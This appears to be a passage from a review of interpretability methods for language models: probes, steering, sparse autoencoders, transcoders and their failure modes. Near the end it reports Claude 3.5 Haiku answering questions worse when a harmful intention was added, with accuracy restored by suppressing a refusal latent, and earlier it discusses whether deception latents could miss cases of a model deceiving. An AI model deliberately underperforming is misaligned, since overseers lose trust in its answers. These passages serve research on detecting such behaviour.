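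The match is encouraging, but Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and measured overlap only in the output head, the final matrix that turns an activation vector into a score for each token. A model with more than 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions cannot give them all perpendicular directions there, so overlap in the head tells us little about the earlier layers, which do most of the computation. Shi and colleagues accept that the fit supports this account of the head, but not that it explains how loss falls across the whole network. Other theories also predict power laws, so we cannot use a similar exponent to choose between them. A stronger test would change the model's width or the features' frequencies and check whether the measured interference predicts the resulting change in loss.

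## Methods for finding features

Researchers have to estimate the feature directions in a language model, unlike in a toy network. If they know which concept they are looking for, they can use labelled examples. To find features that nobody has named, they search for a set of directions that can describe many unlabelled activation vectors, using only a few directions for each.

### Directions for named concepts

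To find a direction for "cat", one collects texts that are about cats and texts that are not, runs them all through the model and saves the activation vectors from one layer. The difference-in-means direction is

d = (average vector of the cat texts) − (average vector of the other texts).

A linear probe instead learns a vector b and a constant c so that

probability of "cat" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b · h + c)))

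is close to 1 for the cat texts and close to 0 for the others. Training minimises the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose, as before, that the network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and a happy mood along (0.6, 0.8), and take one text of each kind:

| Text | Activation vector | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (1, −0.75) |
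|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, neutral | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Cat, happy | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |
| No cat, neutral | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| No cat, happy | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |

The averages are (1.3, 0.4) with a cat and (0.3, 0.4) without, so the difference in means is (1, 0), the direction the network writes for "cat". A probe trained for long enough, with no penalty on its weights, approaches a multiple of (1, −0.75), the direction for reading "cat" without interference from the mood.

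The difference in means matched the cat direction because half the texts in each group were happy. If three quarters of the cat texts and one quarter of the others were happy, the difference would be (1.3, 0.4), which is the cat direction plus half the mood direction. The two groups should therefore match in everything except the concept.

According to Barez and colleagues, probes became popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to catalogue the syntactic categories, semantic roles and other information in language models' activations. A probe can score well even when the network has not learned what the probe is meant to detect. Shi and colleagues describe a study of transformers that read chess games, in which probes for whether a player may still castle scored 0.89 out of 1 on a network with random weights. Castling rights correlate with the move number, so the probes could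 score well without any representation of the board.

### Steering and ablation

Two changes to the activation vector can test whether the network uses a direction. Steering adds the direction:

h′ = h + αd,

where α sets the strength. Ablation removes it. If d has length 1, the usual formula is

h′ = h − (h · d)d.

If steering along the "cat" direction makes the model write about cats, the direction is enough to produce that behaviour. If ablating that direction makes the model worse at questions about cats without affecting its other abilities, the model was relying on the direction.

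Overlap complicates both tests. The probe's direction (1, −0.75) equals 1.56 times the cat direction minus 0.94 times the mood direction, so adding it would make a text less happy as well as more about cats. A direction that works well for reading a concept can therefore work poorly for steering. Ablating the cat direction (1, 0) from the happy cat's vector (1.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8), for which the probe's output for "cat" is −0.6 instead of 0, because the ablation also removed part of the mood's contribution. Subtracting 1 × (1, 0), the amount the probe measured, would have left (0.6, 0.8), the correct vector for a happy text without a cat.

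A large α can also push the activation vector far from anything the network normally produces. Careful researchers therefore check that the generated text stays fluent, and compare the effect with adding a random vector of the same length. If ablating a direction has no effect, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept, because other directions may carry the same information.

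Shi and colleagues describe an especially thorough test by Makelov and colleagues. The task for GPT-2 small is to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had established which properties of the sentence matter for this. For each value of each property, the researchers took the average activation vector of sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. Rebuilding activation vectors from these differences preserved the model's behaviour on the task, and removing the differences destroyed it. Editing two of them had much the same effect as inserting the activation vector of a different sentence. The method requires knowing the relevant properties in advance, which is rarely possible for a whole language model.

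### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of properties. It applies sparse coding, the technique behind the word-sense work, to the activation vectors of one layer. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a long list of numbers z, and a decoder rebuilds h from them:

z = ReLU(Uh + b),

ĥ = Dz + c.

Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is its direction. Together the directions form a dictionary. It usually has many times more latents than the layer has dimensions. In the basic version the directions have length 1, and training minimises the average of

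|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …).

The first term measures the error in rebuilding h. The second, called an L1 penalty, increases with the number of active latents and the size of their values.

The penalty can be lower for a dictionary that contains the network's own directions. For example, a happy text without a cat has the vector (0.6, 0.8). A dictionary with directions along the two axes needs two latents to rebuild it, with values adding up to 1.4, while a dictionary that contains the mood direction needs only one, with a value of 1.

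A single training step shows how a direction moves. Suppose one latent has the direction (0, 1) and the encoder also reads it with (0, 1), while the only other latent is inactive. With λ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1:

1. The encoder receives h = (0.6, 0.8) and gives the active latent a value of 0.8.
2. The decoder rebuilds (0, 0.8), leaving an error of (0.6, 0).
3. The loss is 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44.
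4. The gradient of the loss with respect to the latent's direction is −2 × 0.8 × (0.6, 0) = (−0.96, 0). A step against it gives (0.096, 1), which becomes about (0.096, 0.995) after rescaling to length 1. The penalty also changes the encoder slightly, lowering the latent's value on this input to 0.78.
5. On the same input, the loss is now about 0.35.

The direction has turned a little towards (0.6, 0.8). Real training averages the gradient over thousands of activation vectors at each step and repeats the step many times. The inactive latent received no gradient, so its weights did not change. A latent that never activates can stay useless for the rest of training, and researchers call it dead.

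### What the later versions change

The L1 penalty makes latents' values too small. Suppose a latent has the right direction and should have the value t. If its actual value is z, the loss is (t − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = t − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, a latent that should have the value 1 gets 0.95 instead. Gated autoencoders avoid this by computing whether a latent is active separately from how large it is, and applying the penalty only to the first computation.

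TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest values for each input, so the researcher sets the number of active latents directly. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI added a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. According to Shi and colleagues, up to 90 per cent of latents in large dictionaries died without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7 per cent died in a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

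TopK autoencoders with a fixed *k* use the same number of latents for simple and complicated inputs. JumpReLU autoencoders instead learn a threshold for each latent, leave values above it unchanged and set the rest to zero. If the values before selection are 3, 0.4 and 0.2, TopK with *k* = 2 keeps 3 and 0.4, while JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 keeps only the 3. JumpReLU's sparsity penalty depends on the number of active latents, not their size, so it does not shrink the values. This number does not change smoothly, so training has to approximate its gradient.

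Matryoshka autoencoders, named after nested Russian dolls, train nested groups of latents, from the first few up to the full dictionary, to each rebuild the activation vector as well as possible without the latents outside the group. This encourages the early latents to represent general properties, because the smaller groups exclude the specialised latents later in the list. In an ordinary dictionary, a latent for words beginning with "l" may fail to activate on "lion" because a specialised "lion" latent already represents the first letter. In a first-letter test on Gemma-2-2B, the nested version lowered a score for this problem from 0.49 to 0.05, but explained two percentage points less of the variance.

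All these versions are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, so they give most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not the model relies on them. Braun and colleagues instead trained autoencoders to preserve the model's output. An ordinary autoencoder had 593 latents clustered around one direction, while a version trained on both the output and activations in later layers had two. Disrupting that direction at positions after the first token barely changed the model's output.

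### From one layer to open dictionaries

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. They extracted many interpretable latents from a one-layer transformer. Some latents corresponded to easily recognised sets of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, so the team could measure how much more likely those tokens were when that latent was active. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model.

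*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. It trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the network. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. About 2 per cent of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary and 65 per cent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live latents.

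One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. To test whether such latents were specific, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each latent's description fitted the texts that activated it. They also changed latents' values and checked whether the studied model's behaviour changed to match the descriptions. They chose these examples because the interpretations were simple, and acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the latents captured the model's computations.

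Most academic work now uses dictionaries that other groups have trained and released, because training a full set takes a lot of computation. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope, from 2024, contained more than 400 autoencoders and took over 20 per cent as much computation as training GPT-3. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the versions tuned for chat. Its dictionaries combine JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) used versions of these dictionaries with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, of which 10 to 150 are meant to be active on an average token.

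The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides TopK dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models. Each dictionary has 32,000 to 128,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active at once. The team trained the dictionaries on its private data, mostly for models that had not been instruction-tuned. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries trained on public text for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Researchers can load many such dictionaries with SAELens, an open software library, and browse latents on the website Neuronpedia.

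The latents in a new dictionary have no labels. One way to label them is to collect the texts that activate each latent most strongly and have a language model describe what those texts share. Another is to start from a concept and find the latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without it. In an example from *Qwen-Scope*, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. Ranking the active latents revealed one for Chinese text, and suppressing it kept the answer in English.

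To steer with a latent, researchers often fix its value at some number α, rebuild the activation vector and add back whatever the dictionary originally failed to rebuild. Because the decoder is linear, this amounts to

h′ = h + (α − zᵢ)Dᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the latent's direction. The intervention is ordinary steering along Dᵢ with a strength that depends on the latent's current value.

### Transcoders and parameter decomposition

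A dictionary describes what a layer contains but not how the next layer uses it. Even with one dictionary before a feed-forward block and another after it, the effect of a latent in the first on a latent in the second passes through thousands of nonlinear neurons and can vary with the input.

A transcoder replaces the block itself. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the block's input and learns to reproduce the block's output. If every feed-forward block has a transcoder, the direct effect of latent *i* on a later latent *j* is

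zᵢ × (Dᵢ · uⱼ),

where Dᵢ is the direction along which latent *i* writes and uⱼ is the vector with which the encoder reads latent *j*. Only zᵢ depends on the input. If zᵢ is 2 and the dot product is 0.3, latent *i* adds 0.6 to latent *j* before its threshold. A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea by letting one latent write to the outputs of several feed-forward blocks.

Researchers draw these effects as a graph of how the model arrived at an answer. The graph matches the original model exactly on the chosen prompt, but only because it includes extra nodes for the transcoders' errors. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the model attended to particular words. A transcoder may also reproduce a block's output by a different method than the block uses. In one analysis of addition, each sum had its own latent, as in a lookup table, so the researchers proposed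 a more compact description.

It is unclear how much transcoders improve on a model's original neurons. Shi and colleagues report that one study found transcoders at least as good as sparse autoencoders at balancing accuracy and sparsity, while tests for the first Gemma Scope found them worse. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise". This fits the evidence that neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as learned directions can.

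Parameter decomposition splits the trained weights instead of the activations. The simplest pieces are pairs of vectors u and v. Given an input h, each pair adds u(v · h) to a matrix's output, so it responds to the direction v in the input and changes the output along u. The pieces must add up to the original matrix, and only a few should matter on any one input. Splitting the weights avoids an ambiguity in tracing connections between features with overlapping directions, where the measured connection between two features also includes contributions from every other feature whose direction overlaps with theirs.

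Bushnaq and colleagues ran the largest test so far in 2026, splitting about 28 million weights of a four-layer language model into 38,912 pieces. During training, the method searched for combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal would change the output, and adjusted the pieces to prevent this. Between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces remained in use whether the researchers allowed half as many pieces or four times as many, while the number of live transcoder latents grew with the dictionary. This suggests that the number of pieces in use depends more on the network than on the number the researchers allow. However, a longer search found supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically, and the model was far smaller than those with open dictionaries.

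### Comparing the methods on 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared labelled directions with SAE latents on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to match it. For the methods that use labels, a language model helped produce 144 training texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

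The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers intervened on its activations. Another model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0.

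| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the difference in means detected concepts almost equally well, but the probe steered less than half as well. This would fit with probes finding directions for reading, as in the cat example, but the benchmark did not test that explanation. Choosing latents with labelled texts greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

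Prompting is a hard baseline to beat at steering because developers train these models to follow instructions. It also cannot show whether a particular direction affects the output. The comparison with the difference in means is more informative, and the latents did worse than that method on both tasks. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the latents' poor results to the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract properties.

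Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that what a latent detects, as shown by the texts that activate it, may differ from what it makes the model write. One latent was active on the word "primary", but turning it up strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another latent promoted the word "hair", and moderate steering along it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

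To find latents of the second kind, they computed which tokens each latent's direction should promote, steered along that direction after the neutral words "In my experience," and checked whether those tokens became more likely. They repeated the 500-concept test on Gemma-2-9B. Keeping only latents that passed the token check raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. At the same layers, the published scores for difference in means were 0.322 and 0.158, and prompting scored above 1.07 at both.

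Filtering does improve the scores, but by less than it appears to when they are compared with the original benchmark. Wu and colleagues reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAE latents at the same layers, and much of the difference from those scores was already present in the repeat experiment before any filtering. Filtering also drops the concepts whose latents steer badly, so the higher averages cover fewer concepts than those for the other methods.

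In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents with the tags that users had attached to posts on Stack Exchange forums. The best-matching latents steered about as well as LoRA (a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters) on several forums, but worse than prompting. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent and kept only the strongest matches. The result shows that some latents can steer a concept well, but not that a dictionary has such a latent for every concept we might want.

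There is still no settled way to choose latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that taking the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour is not optimal, and that latents close to a probe's direction can work about as well. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a latent's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model. A difference in means is a simpler place to start for a named concept with good labelled examples, while dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for.

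### A ladder of claims

These methods produce evidence for different claims. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels, which we can condense into four:

| Claim | What it means | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A stated readout recovers the property from the activation vector | Accuracy on new inputs, compared with an untrained network |
| Correctly identified | The estimated direction is the one along which the network writes the feature | Comparison with known directions, or a proof whose assumptions hold |
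| Causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the proposed route | Steering or ablation, compared with suitable control directions |
| Explanatory | An account of the computation predicts what the network will do | Correct predictions for interventions that played no part in building the account |

The claims become more ambitious from top to bottom, but a claim can be true even when the one above it is false. For example, the mixed direction (1.3, 0.4) would steer a model towards cats even though it isn't the true cat direction. A network may also represent a feature correctly and never use it.

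Confirming that a method has found the true features is especially hard in a language model, because their directions are unknown. If the model still works when an autoencoder's reconstructions replace its activation vectors, the dictionary has kept most of what the model needs, but this doesn't show that each latent is one of the network's features. Similarly, a transcoder can reproduce a block's outputs without explaining how the block computes them.

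Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet. Changing these latents affected what the model wrote, which supports the claim that the model uses them. But the researchers warned that a model can represent the concept of lying, or be able to lie, without lying in practice. To call such a latent a lie detector, researchers would have to show that it is active when the model itself is deceiving someone, not only when a text mentions deception.

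## When a recovered feature is not the network's own

Even if a latent is active on twenty texts that all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the network may not have a feature for the bridge that it writes along the latent's direction. The latent may be inactive on other texts about the bridge, and another dictionary trained on the same activation vectors may divide them along different directions. The direction may also group similar texts without playing any part in the network's computation. The BERT study showed that even random directions can look meaningful. Shi and colleagues report that people found a pattern in the top sentences for 82 per cent of random directions, but in only 14 per cent of sets of random sentences.

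### How a general latent comes to miss cases

The pressure to use few latents can itself make a latent differ from the network's own feature. In 2025 Chanin and colleagues showed this with two features, the second of which occurs only with the first. For example, feature 1 could be "the word starts with S" and feature 2 "the word is *short*". Their directions w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, and an active feature has the value 1. The layer then produces only three activation vectors: 0 for words that don't start with S, w₁ + w₂ for "short", and w₁ for every other S word.

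Now take a dictionary with two latents and no biases, and let δ be any number from 0 to 1:

z₁ = ReLU((w₁ − δw₂) · h), with direction D₁ = w₁,

z₂ = ReLU(w₂ · h), with direction D₂ = w₂ + δw₁.

At δ = 0, the latents match the two features. Raising δ moves part of the general feature into the "short" latent's direction and lowers the general latent's value by the same amount.

| Input | z₁ | z₂ | Reconstruction | Sum of values |
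|---|---|---|---|---|
| No initial S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another S word | 1 | 0 | w₁ | 1 |
| "short" | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁ = w₁ + w₂ | 2 − δ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so only the L1 penalty distinguishes these dictionaries, and it is lowest at δ = 1. There, the latent for S words is inactive on "short", and the "short" latent carries both features. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. Requiring directions of length 1 does not prevent it, because the sum of the latent values still falls from 2 to 1.41, even though the value of the "short" latent rises to √2 at δ = 1. The training objective therefore favors absorption, but this does not show that training always ends there.

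Reading the general latent's top examples would not reveal the problem, because they would all start with S. A latent for deception could have the same fault, and would then miss the kinds of deception for which the dictionary has a more specific latent.

Chanin and colleagues found such a case in Gemma-2-2B. One latent agreed fairly well with a linear probe for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a score of 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms). But it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, yet ablating this latent lowered the model's raw score for the correct first letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6. Ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction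 from the "short" latent, which shows that the small overlap carried the information about the first letter.

Average absorption rates across many dictionaries reached about 35 per cent, and they were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. These rates depend on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and they concern only spelling. The test cannot detect absorption from layer 18 onwards in the 26-layer model, because the information about the letter has moved to another position in the text. The case of "short" is good evidence that absorption happens in a trained model, but nobody knows how common it is for concepts such as honesty.

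### Splitting and merging

A latent in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Splitting can be an improvement, as in Barez and colleagues' example of a latent for "bank" that divides into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But it can also lower the training loss when the data contain no more features to find. Makelov and colleagues drew data from two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so the correct number of features was two. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two, for every sparsity penalty up to a fairly high level. The number of latents about a topic is therefore a poor guide to how many features the network uses to represent it.

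They found something similar in GPT-2 small on the task of deciding whether Mary or John receives the drink. The model tracks which of two positions a name occupies, but the dictionary split this information across at least ten latents, each active on its own small set of prompts with no recognisable theme.

A dictionary with too few latents may merge two features that often occur together, because one latent for their mixture can reduce the reconstruction error more than a latent for either feature alone. Allowing too few active latents per input has a similar effect. Whether such a mixture is an error depends on the network. The toy networks that ran short of dimensions stored only the sum of two co-occurring features, so a dictionary with one latent for that sum would describe those networks correctly.

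No dictionary size avoids all these problems. In a comparison of more than 200 dictionaries, increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and made the latents easier to describe, but worsened absorption for every kind of autoencoder except Matryoshka. Leask and colleagues trained a smaller dictionary on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The smaller dictionary explained 55 per cent of the variance in those directions, using about four of its latents for each one. So a latent that looks elementary at one width may be a combination of several latents at another.

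### Dictionaries trained from different random starts

Researchers can train an autoencoder twice on the same activation vectors, starting from different random weights, and compare the results. Leask and colleagues did this with two dictionaries of 3,072 latents, and 94 per cent of the directions in one had a partner in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Barez and colleagues, summarising the literature, report that often fewer than half of the latents reappear. These figures depend on the dictionaries and on what counts as a match. A threshold of 0.7 is fairly lenient because it accepts directions 45 degrees apart, although two random directions in a space of this size would almost never be that close.

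Two dictionaries can capture the same information with different directions. Suppose a network uses a plane in which no pair of axes is special. One dictionary might learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might learn the same pair rotated by 30 degrees, (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87). Either pair can describe every vector in the plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in 2026. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new run. The latents that reappeared reliably carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns and had little effect individually. But the unstable latents lay mainly in a relatively low-dimensional subspace that did reappear. The network may therefore use the subspace even if no particular direction in it is special.

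Stability does not prove that a dictionary is correct either. Archetypal dictionaries appeared unusually stable, but Brzozowski and Chung noticed that every run began from the same starting directions. Their extra stability vanished when the runs had independent starts.

This instability is a serious obstacle to comparing checkpoints. If two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint differ on a direction, a similar difference between dictionaries trained on two checkpoints does not show that the network has changed.

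### Dictionaries with nearly random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests would detect that a dictionary had learned the wrong directions. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

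When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other kinds of autoencoder explained roughly two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found only three. When some features were much more common than others, all four kinds explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The test is demanding because one feature is active for every five dimensions, but TopK's success with equally common features shows that the features in that version, at least, were recoverable.

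They trained dictionaries on real activation vectors, mostly from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, under three restrictions. The first froze the latents' directions at their random starting values. The second let the directions move, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher. The third froze the encoder, which determines the inputs that activate each latent. Everything else in the dictionary could still learn.

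The restricted dictionaries, whose directions stayed near their starting values, nearly matched fully trained ones. In one test, a language model described each latent, and another model used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 88 per cent of the time for the restricted dictionaries and 90 per cent for a trained one. In tests of how well a single latent detects a concept, the restricted dictionaries scored 0.69 and the trained ones 0.72. Another test measured whether editing latents could make the network place Paris in Japan while leaving other facts about the city unchanged. The restricted version scored 0.73 and the trained one 0.72.

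A cosine similarity of 0.8 is a loose standard for "near", because it allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. A direction that turns that far can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The restricted dictionaries therefore had plenty of room to learn.

Frozen directions are a cleaner control, and they did clearly worse on two of the tests. They explained 58 per cent of the variance, compared with 79 per cent for directions that could move a little and 85 per cent for trained ones. On the editing test they scored between 0.57 and 0.62. But they detected concepts with a single latent as well as a trained dictionary did, and both scored 0.70 in one comparison. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

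Shi and colleagues identify other tests that separate trained from random directions. When the detector could use five latents instead of one, the restricted dictionaries scored 3 to 8 per cent lower than the trained ones. A dictionary with frozen directions was also markedly worse than trained ones at controlling how GPT-2 small chooses between Mary and John. But the editing test was uninformative at two other sites, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, because trained and restricted dictionaries both scored near 0.5.

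Some benchmark scores have a more basic fault. One ranked a dictionary built from the true feature directions and their exact values below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues reasonably describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries rather than a judgment of the method. Training improves the directions, but a convincing description or a good score for detecting one concept is weak evidence that training has found the network's own directions.

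### What dictionaries leave out

Even a good dictionary fails to rebuild part of each activation vector, and researchers sometimes call this residual "dark matter". Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance in one layer of Gemma 2 9B with the formula

0.186 + 2.708 / N^0.317,

where N is the number of latents. The formula gives about 31 per cent for 16,000 latents and 22 per cent for a million, and it never falls below 18.6 per cent. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries they tested, so a different method might still get below it.

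The size of the residual was largely predictable from the activation vector, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95, and large dictionaries tended to fail on the same passages as small ones, so the residual is not just noise. It may include features too rare for the dictionary to have learned, as well as information that is active on nearly every input, which a sparsity penalty discourages a dictionary from including.

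The omitted parts can affect the model's behaviour. When Marks and colleagues deleted the residual from their account of how a model performed a task, the account largely stopped working. In an 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied with cross-layer transcoders, 39 per cent of the influence on the output, weighted by strength, passed through the transcoders' errors. Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged its explanations satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

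A dictionary can also describe a feature in the wrong form. Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the part of the activation vector in the plane of the circle had most of the effect of replacing the whole vector. This shows that the models use information in that plane, but not that they compute by moving around the circle. GPT-2 small had clear circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly.

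A sparse autoencoder has no latent for a circle as a whole. Because latents cannot be negative, covering the circle takes at least three directions instead of two perpendicular axes, and using more can reduce the sparsity penalty. With four evenly spaced directions of length 1, the values needed to rebuild a point on a circle of radius 1 add up to 1.27 on average. With eight directions the sum is 1.05, and with 24 it is 1.01. As latents are added, each covers a shorter arc, and someone who studied them one at a time might report 24 features and never notice the circle.

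Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, calculated how this could affect very large dictionaries. Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and giving *n* latents to a feature reduces its loss to 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α, a dictionary with N latents finds a number of features proportional only to N^((1+β)/(1+α)). The share of latents that contribute a new feature then shrinks towards zero as N grows, because giving more latents to a common curved feature keeps reducing the loss more than learning another rare feature does. In one simulation, a single curved feature took up so many latents that a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

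Michaud and colleagues could not say whether real dictionaries behave this way. When the points on their artificial curves also varied in distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped adding latents early. Bhalla and colleagues later found that dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B do cover curved features with many local latents. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to a decade and others to the final digit. The researchers could reassemble several such groups of latents by checking which were active together, even where the cosine similarities between their directions did not reveal the groups.

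### A small component with a large effect

Autoencoders favour the directions along which activations vary most, and a 2026 Anthropic study by Gurnee and colleagues shows that this can be misleading. The study used the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic describes as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens measures how a small change in the activation vector would alter the model's chance of producing that token, now or later in the text. Averaging these measurements over many texts gives one vector per token.

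The researchers obtained a vector for a concept by asking the model to talk about it and subtracting the average vector for a hundred other concepts. They then split the result into the part that the best 16 lens vectors could rebuild and a remainder. The first part typically held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, which made it about a quarter as long as the whole vector. When they swapped this part for another concept's, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5 per cent, although it held well over 90 per cent of the variance.

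Some of this difference comes from the method itself, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words. The remainder did surprisingly little, though it may still matter for grammar or other things the task did not measure. The study used Anthropic's own models, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

This result means that an autoencoder could lose the entire influential component and still explain 93 per cent of the concept vector's variance. The study did not test whether existing dictionaries lose this component, but it found that few of their directions align with it and that the rest mostly represent syntax and other low-level properties.

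### What the failures do not refute

None of this shows that networks lack superposition. The derivation of absorption used two perpendicular directions in a space with room for both, so the error came entirely from the autoencoder's objective. The objective was also the only source of error when a dictionary used 1,000 latents to describe two clouds of points. But these errors are another reason not to treat the number of latents in a dictionary as a count of the layer's features.

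*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, presents a more direct challenge. *Zoom In* described a car feature that appeared to be spread over several neurons for dogs, which became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. The last layer of InceptionV1 once seemed almost impossible to interpret, but with architectural improvements, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of its neurons became easy to interpret. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output, have one main function. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), argues that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable.

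If these results hold up, they undermine the argument from polysemantic neurons, and researchers should look at neurons before training a dictionary. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how one distinguishes one job from several. The results also have little bearing on the residual stream. In the 1.48-billion-parameter model described earlier, each block has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output directions could not all be perpendicular even if every neuron had a single job.

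The other defence of dictionaries is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. For known concepts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on latents did worse on average than ordinary linear probes when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data. But that comparison does not measure the value of finding an unexpected concept. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for security flaws in code, covering both actual flaws and abstract discussion of them, without needing a list of concepts to look for.

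A dictionary can be useful for this purpose even if many of its latents are wrong, provided someone tests the promising ones by steering and ablation and checks for side effects, as Barez and colleagues recommend. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48 per cent when the researchers added a harmful intention. Suppressing a single latent for refusal raised it back to 93 per cent. The latent clearly affected these answers, although the researchers did not report a broad check for side effects.

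### How laboratories have changed course

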